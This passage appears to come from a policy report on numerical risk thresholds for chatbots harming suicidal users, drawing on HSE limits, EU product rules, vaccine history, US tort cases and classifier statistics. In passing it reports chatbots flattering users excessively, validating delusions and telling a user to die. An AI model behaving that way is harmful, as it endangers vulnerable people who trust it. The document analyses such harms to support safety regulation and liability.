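where $F(N)$ is the highest tolerable yearly frequency and $a$ sets how steeply it falls. If $a$ is 1, an accident that kills 500 people may occur a tenth as often as one that kills 50. If $a$ is 2, it may occur only a hundredth as often, so one disaster with 500 deaths counts as worse than ten with 50 each. Choosing $a$ is therefore a moral decision about whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

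### The EU Safety Gate grid

Authorities in the European Union use a grid to rate dangerous products before warning one another through a system called Safety Gate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024 and replaced guidelines from 2019, sets out the current version. The grid has four levels of harm, from injuries that first aid can treat to harm that could be fatal or cause more than about 10% disability, and eight bands for the probability that the harm occurs during the product's foreseeable lifetime.

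For harm at the highest severity level, the risk is "serious" if the probability is above 1 in 10,000, "high" down to 1 in 100,000, "medium" down to 1 in a million and "low" below that. Minor harm never rates as "serious", even if it is more likely than not.

An authority estimates the probability of harm by breaking the path to it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. If severe outputs are a thousand times as common in at-risk conversations as elsewhere, about six occur in at-risk conversations each week, or 312 a year. The example product has 75,000 at-risk users, so each has a 1 in 240 chance of receiving such an output in a year. If 1 in 100 of these outputs leads to a death, each user's yearly risk of death is 1 in 24,000, which rates as high. Over three years, the risk would be 1 in 8,000, which rates as serious.

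It isn't clear what counts as a chatbot's lifetime. A deployer that replaced its model every two months and treated each new model as a new product could report a risk of 1 in 144,000, which rates as medium, even though its users would be in just as much danger.

The regulation requires authorities to consider the type of user, including vulnerable people, and to use the highest rating if different scenarios produce different ones. A low risk to the average user therefore can't offset a high risk to someone in crisis. Authorities can also presume a serious risk without any calculation if severe or life-threatening harm is probable and users can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves. These conditions might apply to a suicidal person who trusts a chatbot, although the regulation's own examples are physical products, such as highly flammable nightwear for children. The UK government's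 *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)*, which succeeded the EU method in Britain, has a separate section on psychological harm.

### The withdrawal of RotaShield

Deciding whether a product should stay on the market sometimes requires knowing more than the probability and severity of harm. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and dehydration in young children. Before vaccination, almost every American child caught the virus and about 1 in 65 went to hospital, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *rotavirus vaccine*.

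US regulators approved the vaccine RotaShield on 31 August 1998. A case study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that the manufacturer had already listed intussusception as a possible side effect. In intussusception, the bowel folds in on itself, which cuts off its blood supply and can kill. Within a year, a national reporting system had received reports of a cluster of cases. A follow-up study found that the risk was about 37 times as high as normal between three and seven days after the first dose. That amounted to roughly one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated children. RotaShield came off the US market in 1999.

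On hospital admissions alone, the vaccine looks worthwhile, since about 154 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children would go to hospital with rotavirus. But it prevented few deaths in the United States, where hospitals could usually treat dehydration. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk*, which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers, found that concern for public confidence in vaccination strongly influenced the decision. Several unrelated vaccine controversies were under way at the time. The balance was different in poorer countries, because rotavirus was still killing about 450,000 young children a year worldwide in 2008.

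PATH's *Weighing the risks and benefits of vaccines* explains that regulators then required trials of more than 60,000 infants before licensing new rotavirus vaccines. The rule of three shows roughly why. If half the infants get the vaccine and it causes no intussusception among those 30,000, the trial rules out a rate above 1 in 10,000, which was RotaShield's rate. The actual statistics are more complicated because some infants develop intussusception without the vaccine.

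The trials found no increased risk, but monitoring after release found one to six extra cases per 100,000 children in several countries. This time the vaccines stayed in use. The Health Sciences Authority's *An update on the risk of intussusception with rotavirus vaccines* reports an analysis of one of them, Rotarix, in Mexico and Brazil. Rotarix caused about one extra case per 51,000 infants in Mexico and one per 68,000 in Brazil, with five deaths a year in total, while preventing about 1,300 deaths and 80,000 hospital admissions.

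The later vaccines were safer than RotaShield, and they had no obviously safer replacement. A chatbot deployer can likewise check whether a safer model is available. If last year's model offers nearly the same benefits with half as many severe outputs, even a very low rate of severe outputs doesn't justify keeping the new one. However, the deployer is in a weaker position than the vaccine officials because it has no comparable estimate of how many deaths its product prevents.

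### One in a million for the example product

HSE's broadly acceptable threshold is a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, which equals 50 deaths a year across the example product's 50 million users. The product has 520 severe outputs a year, so it meets the threshold if fewer than about 9.6% of them lead to a death.

Applied to the 75,000 at-risk users alone, the same threshold allows 0.075 deaths a year, or about one every 13 years. If these users receive 312 severe outputs a year, meeting the threshold requires that fewer than about 0.024% of those outputs, or 1 in 4,160, lead to a death. This permitted chance of death per severe output is 400 times lower than in the calculation for all users.

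The next table shows what this means for different chances of harm. It counts only deaths among at-risk users.

| Chance that a severe output leads to a death | Deaths a year | Yearly risk averaged over all users | Yearly risk per at-risk user | HSE region for at-risk users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 31 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2,400 | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 100 | 3.1 | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 24,000 | Tolerable |
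| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 240,000 | Tolerable |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 2.4 million | Broadly acceptable |

The risk averaged over all users is broadly acceptable in every row, even when the chatbot causes 31 deaths a year among people in crisis.

HSE's approach supports looking at at-risk users separately. Domestic gas, a close parallel, killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year in the late 1990s, which is below the one-in-a-million line. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because landlords who skipped simple safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, in greater danger. HSE also uses different criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes when it advises on building near chemical plants.

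In most assessments, HSE imagines a *hypothetical person* with a particular exposure to the hazard, using as many such people as it needs to represent different groups. It recommends considering separate assessments for especially vulnerable people and for particular periods of time. Both recommendations apply to a user in the middle of a crisis.

Treating the 75,000 at-risk users as a fixed group is a simplification, because crises end and other people's begin. If each crisis lasted four weeks, 975,000 different people would go through one in a year. A limit of one in a million would then allow almost one death a year, and up to 0.31% of the 312 outputs could be fatal. But HSE has a reason not to relax the limit this way, since an employer could make a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers before any of them had done it for long. Calculating the risk for a hypothetical person who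 stays in crisis all year avoids this problem, though it overstates the yearly risk for most real users.

A product that fails the one-in-a-million test can still be tolerable. If 1 in 100 severe outputs to at-risk users leads to a death, the example product is in the tolerable region, and the deployer must take every reasonably practicable precaution. Preventing one severe output is then worth about $85,000, averaged over all 520 and using the US value of a statistical life. The safeguard described earlier adds 20,000 minor failures for each severe output it prevents, which costs $2,000 if a minor failure costs 10 cents. Because this cost is far less than the benefit, HSE's test would require the deployer to install the safeguard.

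### The choice of unit

"One in a million" has no fixed meaning until the deployer chooses what to count. The options below assume that conversations with the example product average ten replies.

| Unit | Number a year | Deaths allowed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 52 billion | 52,000 |
| One conversation | 5.2 billion | 5,200 |
| One year of use by one person | 50 million | 50 |
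| One year at risk for one person | 75,000 | 0.075 |

A limit per conversation would allow the chatbot to cause more deaths than the roughly 4,500 suicides expected among its users without any chatbot effect. The number of deaths allowed would also rise with every additional conversation, however trivial. HSE sets its limits per person per year, so someone who chats more often isn't allowed a higher risk. Companies can still use rates per conversation to test models, but they should derive those rates from a limit on the risk to each person.

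The unit also affects whether safety seems to be improving. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) combined OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. Between 2024 and 2025, exposure roughly tripled while estimated total suicide-related harm grew by about 70%, so harm per exposure fell by more than 40%. These estimates involve a good deal of interpolation, but total harm and harm per exposure could easily diverge like this in any fast-growing product.

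### Unknown chance of harm and users already in danger

All these tests depend on the chance that a severe output leads to a death, which nobody has measured. When HSE is very unsure how likely a harm is, it concentrates on the consequences and, at the extreme, assumes that the harm will happen. On that assumption, the example product's at-risk users would face a 1 in 240 risk of death each year, which is plainly unacceptable. The assumption is surely too pessimistic here, because most people who receive a severe output probably survive it.

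A rough estimate may be enough, because the tolerable region for the public spans a hundredfold range of risk. The example product falls within that region if between 0.024% and 2.4% of the severe outputs that reach at-risk users lead to a death. A deployer that can't rule out a figure above 2.4% should act as though its product may be unacceptable, and one that can't show the figure is below 0.024% should keep adding reasonable safeguards.

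Suicidal users also have a much higher risk of death than the people HSE had in mind. HSE calls one in a million extremely small compared with an average background risk of about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. If at-risk users have a 1 in 100 yearly risk from suicide alone, an extra 1 in 24,000 from the chatbot would raise it by only about 0.4%. A deployer might call that negligible, even though the three extra deaths a year would still occur and a high existing risk is normally a reason for more care.

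The larger difficulty is that a bad reply may multiply a person's existing risk instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose a series of replies raised someone's yearly risk of suicide by 1% of its current level. A person at the worldwide average of 9 in 100,000 would gain an extra risk of about 1 in 1.1 million, which is within the range HSE considers broadly acceptable. A person who started at 1 in 100 would gain an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public.

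Counting deaths can't show whether the product meets the limit either. If the yearly suicide risk is 1 in 100, about 750 of the at-risk users would die by suicide each year regardless of the product, and chance variation in that total would hide the 0.075 deaths allowed by the one-in-a-million limit. Investigators can tell which aircraft accidents count toward a limit because a breakup in flight leaves evidence of a failure, but a chatbot deployer has to estimate compliance indirectly, from the rate of severe outputs and an assumed chance of harm.

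### One model for every user

A new version of a chatbot can change its behaviour towards every user on the same day, whereas a worn part usually fails on one aircraft at a time. OpenAI's excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an example of how this can happen. Yearly averages hide such events, because one disastrous month may follow several good years.

Suppose a faulty update made the example product produce severe outputs in 1 in 100 at-risk conversations, or 1,500 a week. If 1 in 100 of those led to a death, 15 people would die each week, and 50 would die in less than a month. HSE's limit for industrial accidents allows an event of that size at most once in 5,000 years. For a deployer that updates its model every two weeks, that is at most one such failure in 130,000 updates.

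No deployer could demonstrate that by testing updates and counting the bad ones. HSE cautions that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks. Deaths spread over a month in many countries may not count as a single event. The figure is more useful as a reason to limit the size of an accident than as a standard for deployers to meet. If the deployer had released the faulty update to only 1% of its users for the first month, the expected number of deaths would have been less than one.

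### Deaths the chatbot prevents

HSE recognises that a dangerous technology can save lives. Electricity kills people every year, at an individual risk of around one in a million, but it also powers life-support machines and heats homes. A chatbot that persuades suicidal people to call for help might prevent more deaths than it causes. If the example product's severe outputs cause 3.1 deaths a year, saving one life in every 2.5 million at-risk conversations would offset those deaths.

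That rate may well be achievable, but it doesn't excuse every severe output. HSE mentions electricity's benefits to explain why society accepts a small remaining risk, not to let suppliers skip precautions. The lives saved elsewhere are relevant to whether a deployer should block a harmful reply only if doing so would also block helpful ones.

The deployer also needs evidence that its chatbot actually saves lives. Vaccine makers get such evidence by running trials and tracking hospital admissions. Until chatbot companies have comparable evidence, regulators should be reluctant to subtract an assumed number of lives saved from the number of deaths.

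### Proposed numbers for AI

AI regulators have not yet adopted thresholds of this kind. Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) examined the main approaches, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. It proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions to which it applies. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without needing access to its internal workings.

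This separates the value judgement from the measurement, which would prevent a deployer from adjusting its limit after seeing the results. The test itself is less suitable for chatbots. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on automatic braking, where it makes small random changes to an input and checks whether the system's answer changes, but a long conversation with a despairing user differs from a safe one by more than small changes. The test also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not true in every field.

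AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI risk modelling, criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% on two measures of whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe public safety risks". According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require developers to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. However, companies largely choose the numerical threshold themselves, as they do for medical devices.

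Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to set common numerical thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For misuse in cyberattacks and biological weapons, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, much like the expected-harm formula. They estimate that unrestricted public access to a model capable of a complete network attack could add roughly $68 billion of harm a year. To keep that harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted access. They stress that these figures rest on their own rough assumptions, and found too little evidence to propose a number for biological risks.

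Anterola and colleagues cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, but not self-harm. Their $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk also includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident. The example product could cause three deaths a year indefinitely without meeting that definition, because each death would be a separate incident. Ziosi and colleagues also mention proposed thresholds for toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. None of these proposals sets a numerical limit for suicide or self-harm linked to chatbots.

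An authority could set a threshold by combining HSE's unit with Levy and Perl's procedure. It would choose an acceptable yearly risk of death for a hypothetical user who is in crisis all year, and the chance of death that deployers must assume for each severe output. If the yearly risk were one in a million and the assumed chance of death were 1 in 1,000, the example product could have 75 severe outputs a year in its at-risk conversations, or about one per 104,000 of those conversations. By the rule of three, 312,000 at-risk conversations without a severe output, or about two weeks of traffic, would be enough to show that the product meets this limit. If the assumed chance of death were 1 in 100, the limit would be ten times as strict and the check would take about five months.

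Under either assumption, the example product's current rate of 1 in 25,000 at-risk conversations fails the stricter limit but would meet HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows 100 times as many severe outputs. The deployer would therefore have to keep improving the product but would not have to withdraw it.

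## When the law treats a rare harm as unreasonable

Safety regulators set limits before anyone is hurt, while courts usually start with a death or an injury and ask whether the company should have prevented it. American judges weigh the danger against the burden of reducing it and consider what the company knew. They have no agreed rate below which a harm is too rare to matter.

### Hand's formula

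In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on the burden of taking it ($B$), the probability of an accident without it ($P$) and the loss if the accident happens ($L$). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if

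$$B < P \times L$$

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and had to bear part of the loss.

The safeguard described earlier cuts the example product's severe outputs from ten a week to five and adds 100,000 minor failures. At 10 cents per minor failure, $B$ is $10,000 a week. If 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, and a life is worth $14.2 million, the harm prevented each week is

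$$P \times L = \frac{5}{1{,}000} \times \$14{,}200{,}000 = \$71{,}000$$

Omitting the safeguard would therefore be negligent. If only 1 in 10,000 severe outputs leads to a death, the safeguard prevents $7,100 of harm a week, and omitting it would be reasonable. Omitting it would become negligent if the rate rose above about 1 in 7,100.

In court, the two sides would dispute all three inputs. The 100,000 extra failures inconvenience users and cost the company little, so a bereaved family could argue that $B$ is close to zero. The company would reply that a worse chatbot is a real burden on millions of people, and that it would needlessly refuse some users in crisis. $P$ depends on the unmeasured chance of death, and jurors who already know that someone died may overestimate how likely the death looked beforehand. The $14.2 million used for $L$ is a regulator's figure. In a California wrongful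 death suit, relatives recover mainly the financial support and companionship they lost, which a jury may value at much more or much less.

Juries rarely see the formula, since judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. A company that writes down such a calculation also risks having it used against it in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. The court condemned Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Ford had known of cheap fixes and put them off, so the judgment doesn't make every comparison of costs and risks improper. But a deployer that rejects a safeguard because of such a comparison should expect a jury to read it.

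### Defective designs

Hand's formula is a test of negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless. If a chatbot is legally a product, its maker may also face *strict liability*, which doesn't require that proof. Most American states recognise strict liability for manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

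A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a weak spot in one glass bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for the resulting injuries, no matter how rare such bottles are or how carefully it inspected them. If courts applied this rule to severe outputs, deployers would be liable for every injury those outputs caused. The comparison is imperfect because all users get the same model, so there is no faulty copy. A plaintiff could answer that each reply is a separate item, and that Google never intended Gemini to tell a student to die.

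The chatbot suits focus on design and warnings instead. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Raine's parents rely on this test. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, also relies on it. The estate argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", according to the complaint quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

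The failure rate hardly matters under this test, because users don't expect a chatbot to encourage suicide even once in 10 million conversations. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. OpenAI could argue that people don't have settled expectations about how a language model responds to a user's delusion.

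Under the *risk-utility test*, a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. This is close to Hand's comparison, but in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If nobody can tell whether the chance of death in the calculation above is higher or lower than 1 in 7,100, that uncertainty counts against the family in a negligence case but against the deployer under *Barker*. The family still has to prove that the design contributed to the death, which is the hardest part of most known cases.

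Plaintiffs may also struggle to identify which part of a language model is defective. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why such a model produces certain words rather than others. Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by challenging engineers' deliberate design choices, such as including long-term memory, omitting age checks or providing no response when software flags a message.

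### Warnings about very rare harms

A company may have a duty to warn people about a danger even when it has no duty to remove it. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man of 39 was paralysed after taking an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic. The risk was less than one in a million, but a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure people heard about it. At his age, he was about as likely to catch polio without the vaccine as from it, so he could reasonably have refused it.

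By the standard of that case, severe outputs are not too rare to require a warning. Under the assumptions used for the product-safety tests, with 1 in 100 severe outputs fatal, an at-risk user of the example product has a 1 in 24,000 chance each year of dying from one. Courts have been more lenient toward sellers about unusual sensitivities such as allergies. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, requires a warning about an ingredient only if a "substantial number" of people are allergic to it. A deployer could argue that 0.15% of users is not a substantial number, but for the example product that is 75,000 people at any time.

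It is less clear that a warning would have changed what happened. Setzer's mother alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers, and Judge Anne Conway ruled that this was enough for the claim to proceed. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would have seen the warning. A notice that an adult accepts when signing up may be even less likely to help that person in a crisis a year later.

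### Victims who were already in danger

Under the *eggshell-skull rule*, a wrongdoer is liable for the full extent of a victim's injury, even if an existing vulnerability made it worse. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The tissue was already prone to cancer, and he died of cancer three years later. The court held his employer liable for the death, although most people would have had only a burn.

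This rule limits how much Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts can help OpenAI's defense. If the chatbot wrongfully contributed to his death, OpenAI can't escape liability by showing that a less troubled teenager would have survived the same conversations. But the rule doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed, and his earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence that he might have died without the chatbot.

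American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death, with exceptions such as a hospital's duty to patients in its care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. A deployer could compare its chatbot to those counsellors, but the comparison is stronger for a chatbot that failed to refer someone to help than for one that encouraged the person to die.

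*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also argues Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions. Under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, so this defence depends partly on what OpenAI could have expected suicidal users to do.

### Foreseeability after a company has counted its at-risk users

A harm can be foreseeable even if few people are exposed to it. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen dug a trench in a pavement and guarded it with a sloping hammer handle, which was enough to warn sighted pedestrians. Haley, who was blind, missed the handle with his stick, fell in and lost his hearing. About 1 person in 500 was blind, and Britain's highest court held that the board should have expected blind pedestrians and used something like a low fence.

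OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is a similar proportion, about 1 in 670. English cases don't bind American courts, but their reasoning applies easily here. A company that has counted these users can hardly call them unforeseeable, even if it can't predict which of them will receive a severe output.

Counting vulnerable users also changes both sides of Hand's formula. The danger is concentrated in a known group, and the company may be able to protect it without making every conversation worse. Suppose the example product's safeguard ran only in the 1 million conversations a week that seemed most likely to be at-risk, and added minor failures at the same rate as before. It would cause 1,000 extra failures a week instead of 100,000, at a cost of $100. If all the severe outputs occurred in those conversations, omitting the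 safeguard would be negligent if at least 1 in 710,000 severe outputs led to a death.

A company can know that a group of users exists without knowing about any one person in it. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, claim more specifically that someone had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The Raine complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), denies that Raine's death was an "unforeseen edge case" and cites the company's monitoring. Raine died six months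 before OpenAI published its estimates, so the monitoring flags are better evidence than the estimates of what it knew at the time.

This may tempt companies not to look for risks, though less so where courts also consider *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a company should have known. Judge Richard Seeborg, who is hearing the federal Soelberg case, wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on knowledge of the risk, "actual or constructive", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He added that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of him harming his mother. A deployer that has studied only suicide might therefore know too little about violence towards relatives.

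Internal warnings can count against a company long after employees raise them. In the Setzer case, Conway thought it plausible that Google had known Character.AI was defective, partly because Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 about people reading too much into a model's text. Goldman objects that Conway could not yet consider what either company had done about those concerns. This is a reason for companies to record their responses to warnings along with the warnings.

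### Whether a chatbot is a product or a service

Strict liability generally applies to products, while service providers are usually liable only for negligence. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

One argument for this view is that software is not a tangible good. Character.AI made this argument about its chatbot, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. A stronger argument is that a chatbot's replies, like a book's contents, are ideas expressed in words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat an encyclopedia's contents as a product after two people relied on it to identify wild mushrooms and became seriously ill. The court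 reasoned partly that strict liability might discourage people from publishing ideas.

Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over how a company built its system. A manufacturer can test a design, change it for every customer and spread the cost of injuries across all its sales, and a deployer can do the same. Judges have split over this argument in social media cases. National Law Review contrasts two 2023 rulings, a California one that Facebook is more like a service and a federal one in which the judge examined each feature separately.

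Conway followed the second approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Setzer's mother. In her order of 21 May 2025, she treated the app as a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". She noted that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, such as the failure to confirm users' ages. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the order as a sign that American courts are extending this reasoning from social media to AI.

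Goldman considers the distinction illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it shows people. He also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a developer's design choices. His objection is strongest for a single severe output, because a complaint that Gemini told Reddy to die is almost entirely about its words. Someone who became dependent on an app over months can point to its memory, constant availability and lack of age checks. If other courts adopt Conway's distinction, strict liability will probably fit harm from long relationships with companion apps better than harm from isolated glitches.

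Conway's order also affects deployers that rent models from other companies. She let the mother proceed on the theory that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly helped develop the underlying model and integrate it into the app. Goldman warns that this reasoning could make model suppliers strictly liable for their customers' products and might lead them to stop supplying outside developers.

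### Rulings to date

No judge in these cases has found that a chatbot was defective or caused a death. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Conway did this in *Garcia*, allowing claims including wrongful death to proceed and dismissing one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. She wrote that releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm", but she had heard no evidence from the defendants. She was also not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. That July she refused to send the dispute to an appeals court early, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before trial. Her order is therefore one trial judge's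 view, and other courts don't have to follow it.

The order that grouped the California suits, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), decided even less. In it, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court found the cases complex enough for joint management and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. At a hearing in July, the coordinating judge began planning for litigation that could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal still described the product-or-service question as central to the cases.

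On 13 April 2026, Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal Soelberg case, a ruling that was also procedural. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case brought by the mother's estate would resolve the federal one. A jury could find that ChatGPT contributed to the mother's death but not to Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. He did not decide whether either claim was sound.

### Duties under statutes

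Legislatures can impose duties without waiting for a death. Four laws could bear on severe outputs, and none sets a maximum rate.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Standard used instead of a rate |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | In force, but may not cover chatbots | "Unreasonable risk of serious injury or death" |
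| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban in force since 2 February 2025 | Significant harm that has occurred or is "reasonably likely" |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | The safety that a person is entitled to expect |

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts some products, such as customer-service bots, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers a general chatbot. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring suicidal users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation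 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This count leaves out severe outputs, as the audit of Ash did.

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to tell the federal product safety commission immediately about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the commission's rules, even one defective item can count as a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious. A separate provision requires a report once a manufacturer has settled or lost three suits over deaths or grievous injuries involving the same model within two years, regardless of how many people use the product. The act applies to "articles" that companies distribute to consumers, a word that fits a toy with a built-in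 chatbot much better than a website.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not intend the distortion, but a chatbot's random outburst is hard to describe as exploiting anyone. A companion app that deepens a lonely teenager's dependence comes closer. The listed vulnerabilities are mostly lasting traits, so the ban may not cover a healthy adult who becomes suicidal after a divorce, even if that person is extremely vulnerable when using the chatbot.

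The new Product Liability Directive largely settles the dispute in Europe over whether software is a product or a service, because it defines software as a product even when people use it over the internet. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by its foreseeable use and by the needs of the group it is intended for. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. This could help families who can't examine a model.

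The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. A later update that substantially changes a chatbot may bring it under the new rules. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column's incorrect advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours did not make the newspaper a defective product. European deployers may therefore argue, much as Character.AI did, that a harmful reply is information rather than a fault in the software.

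## The costs of safeguards and false alarms

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, so operators have to identify those users. A deployer with millions of conversations a day has to do this mostly with a *classifier*, a program that scores each conversation for how likely the user is to be at risk. A score above the deployer's threshold triggers a response.

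Some safeguards are mild, such as having the chatbot take a more careful tone, suggest a break or show a helpline number, or passing the conversation to a more cautious model. OpenAI was using all four by October 2025. Other safeguards are intrusive, such as having an employee read the conversation, contacting a relative or ending the chat.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the example product's detector catches 90% of at-risk conversations and clears 99% of the rest. Each week it flags 135,000 of the 150,000 at-risk conversations and misses 15,000. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850,000, which adds 998,500 false alarms. About 12% of the 1,133,500 flags are correct.

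| Detector | At-risk conversations caught | At-risk conversations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, clears 99% | 135,000 | 15,000 | 998,500 | 12% |
| Catches 100%, clears 99% | 150,000 | 0 | 998,500 | 13% |
| Catches 90%, clears 99.9% | 135,000 | 15,000 | 99,850 | 57% |
| Catches 50%, clears 99.99% | 75,000 | 75,000 | 9,985 | 88% |

Catching every real case barely changes the last column, because there are 666 ordinary conversations for each at-risk one. To make flags more reliable, engineers have to get the detector to flag a smaller share of ordinary conversations.

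With the first detector, the average user would set off about one false alarm a year, but a nurse, a crime novelist or someone grieving for a friend might set one off every week.

A classifier's scores can also overstate the risk. Engineers often train a classifier on a set in which half the conversations are at-risk, because a random sample would contain too few. On that set, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a conversation is at-risk. In the example product's traffic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 666 rather than even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 666, or a probability of about 1.3%. Before choosing a threshold, the deployer needs to convert scores into probabilities that hold for the product's traffic, for instance by having clinicians read a sample of conversations at each score.

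### Matching the response to the probability

Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation is at-risk, $b$ the net benefit of responding if it is, and $c$ the cost of responding if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when $pb > (1-p)c$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

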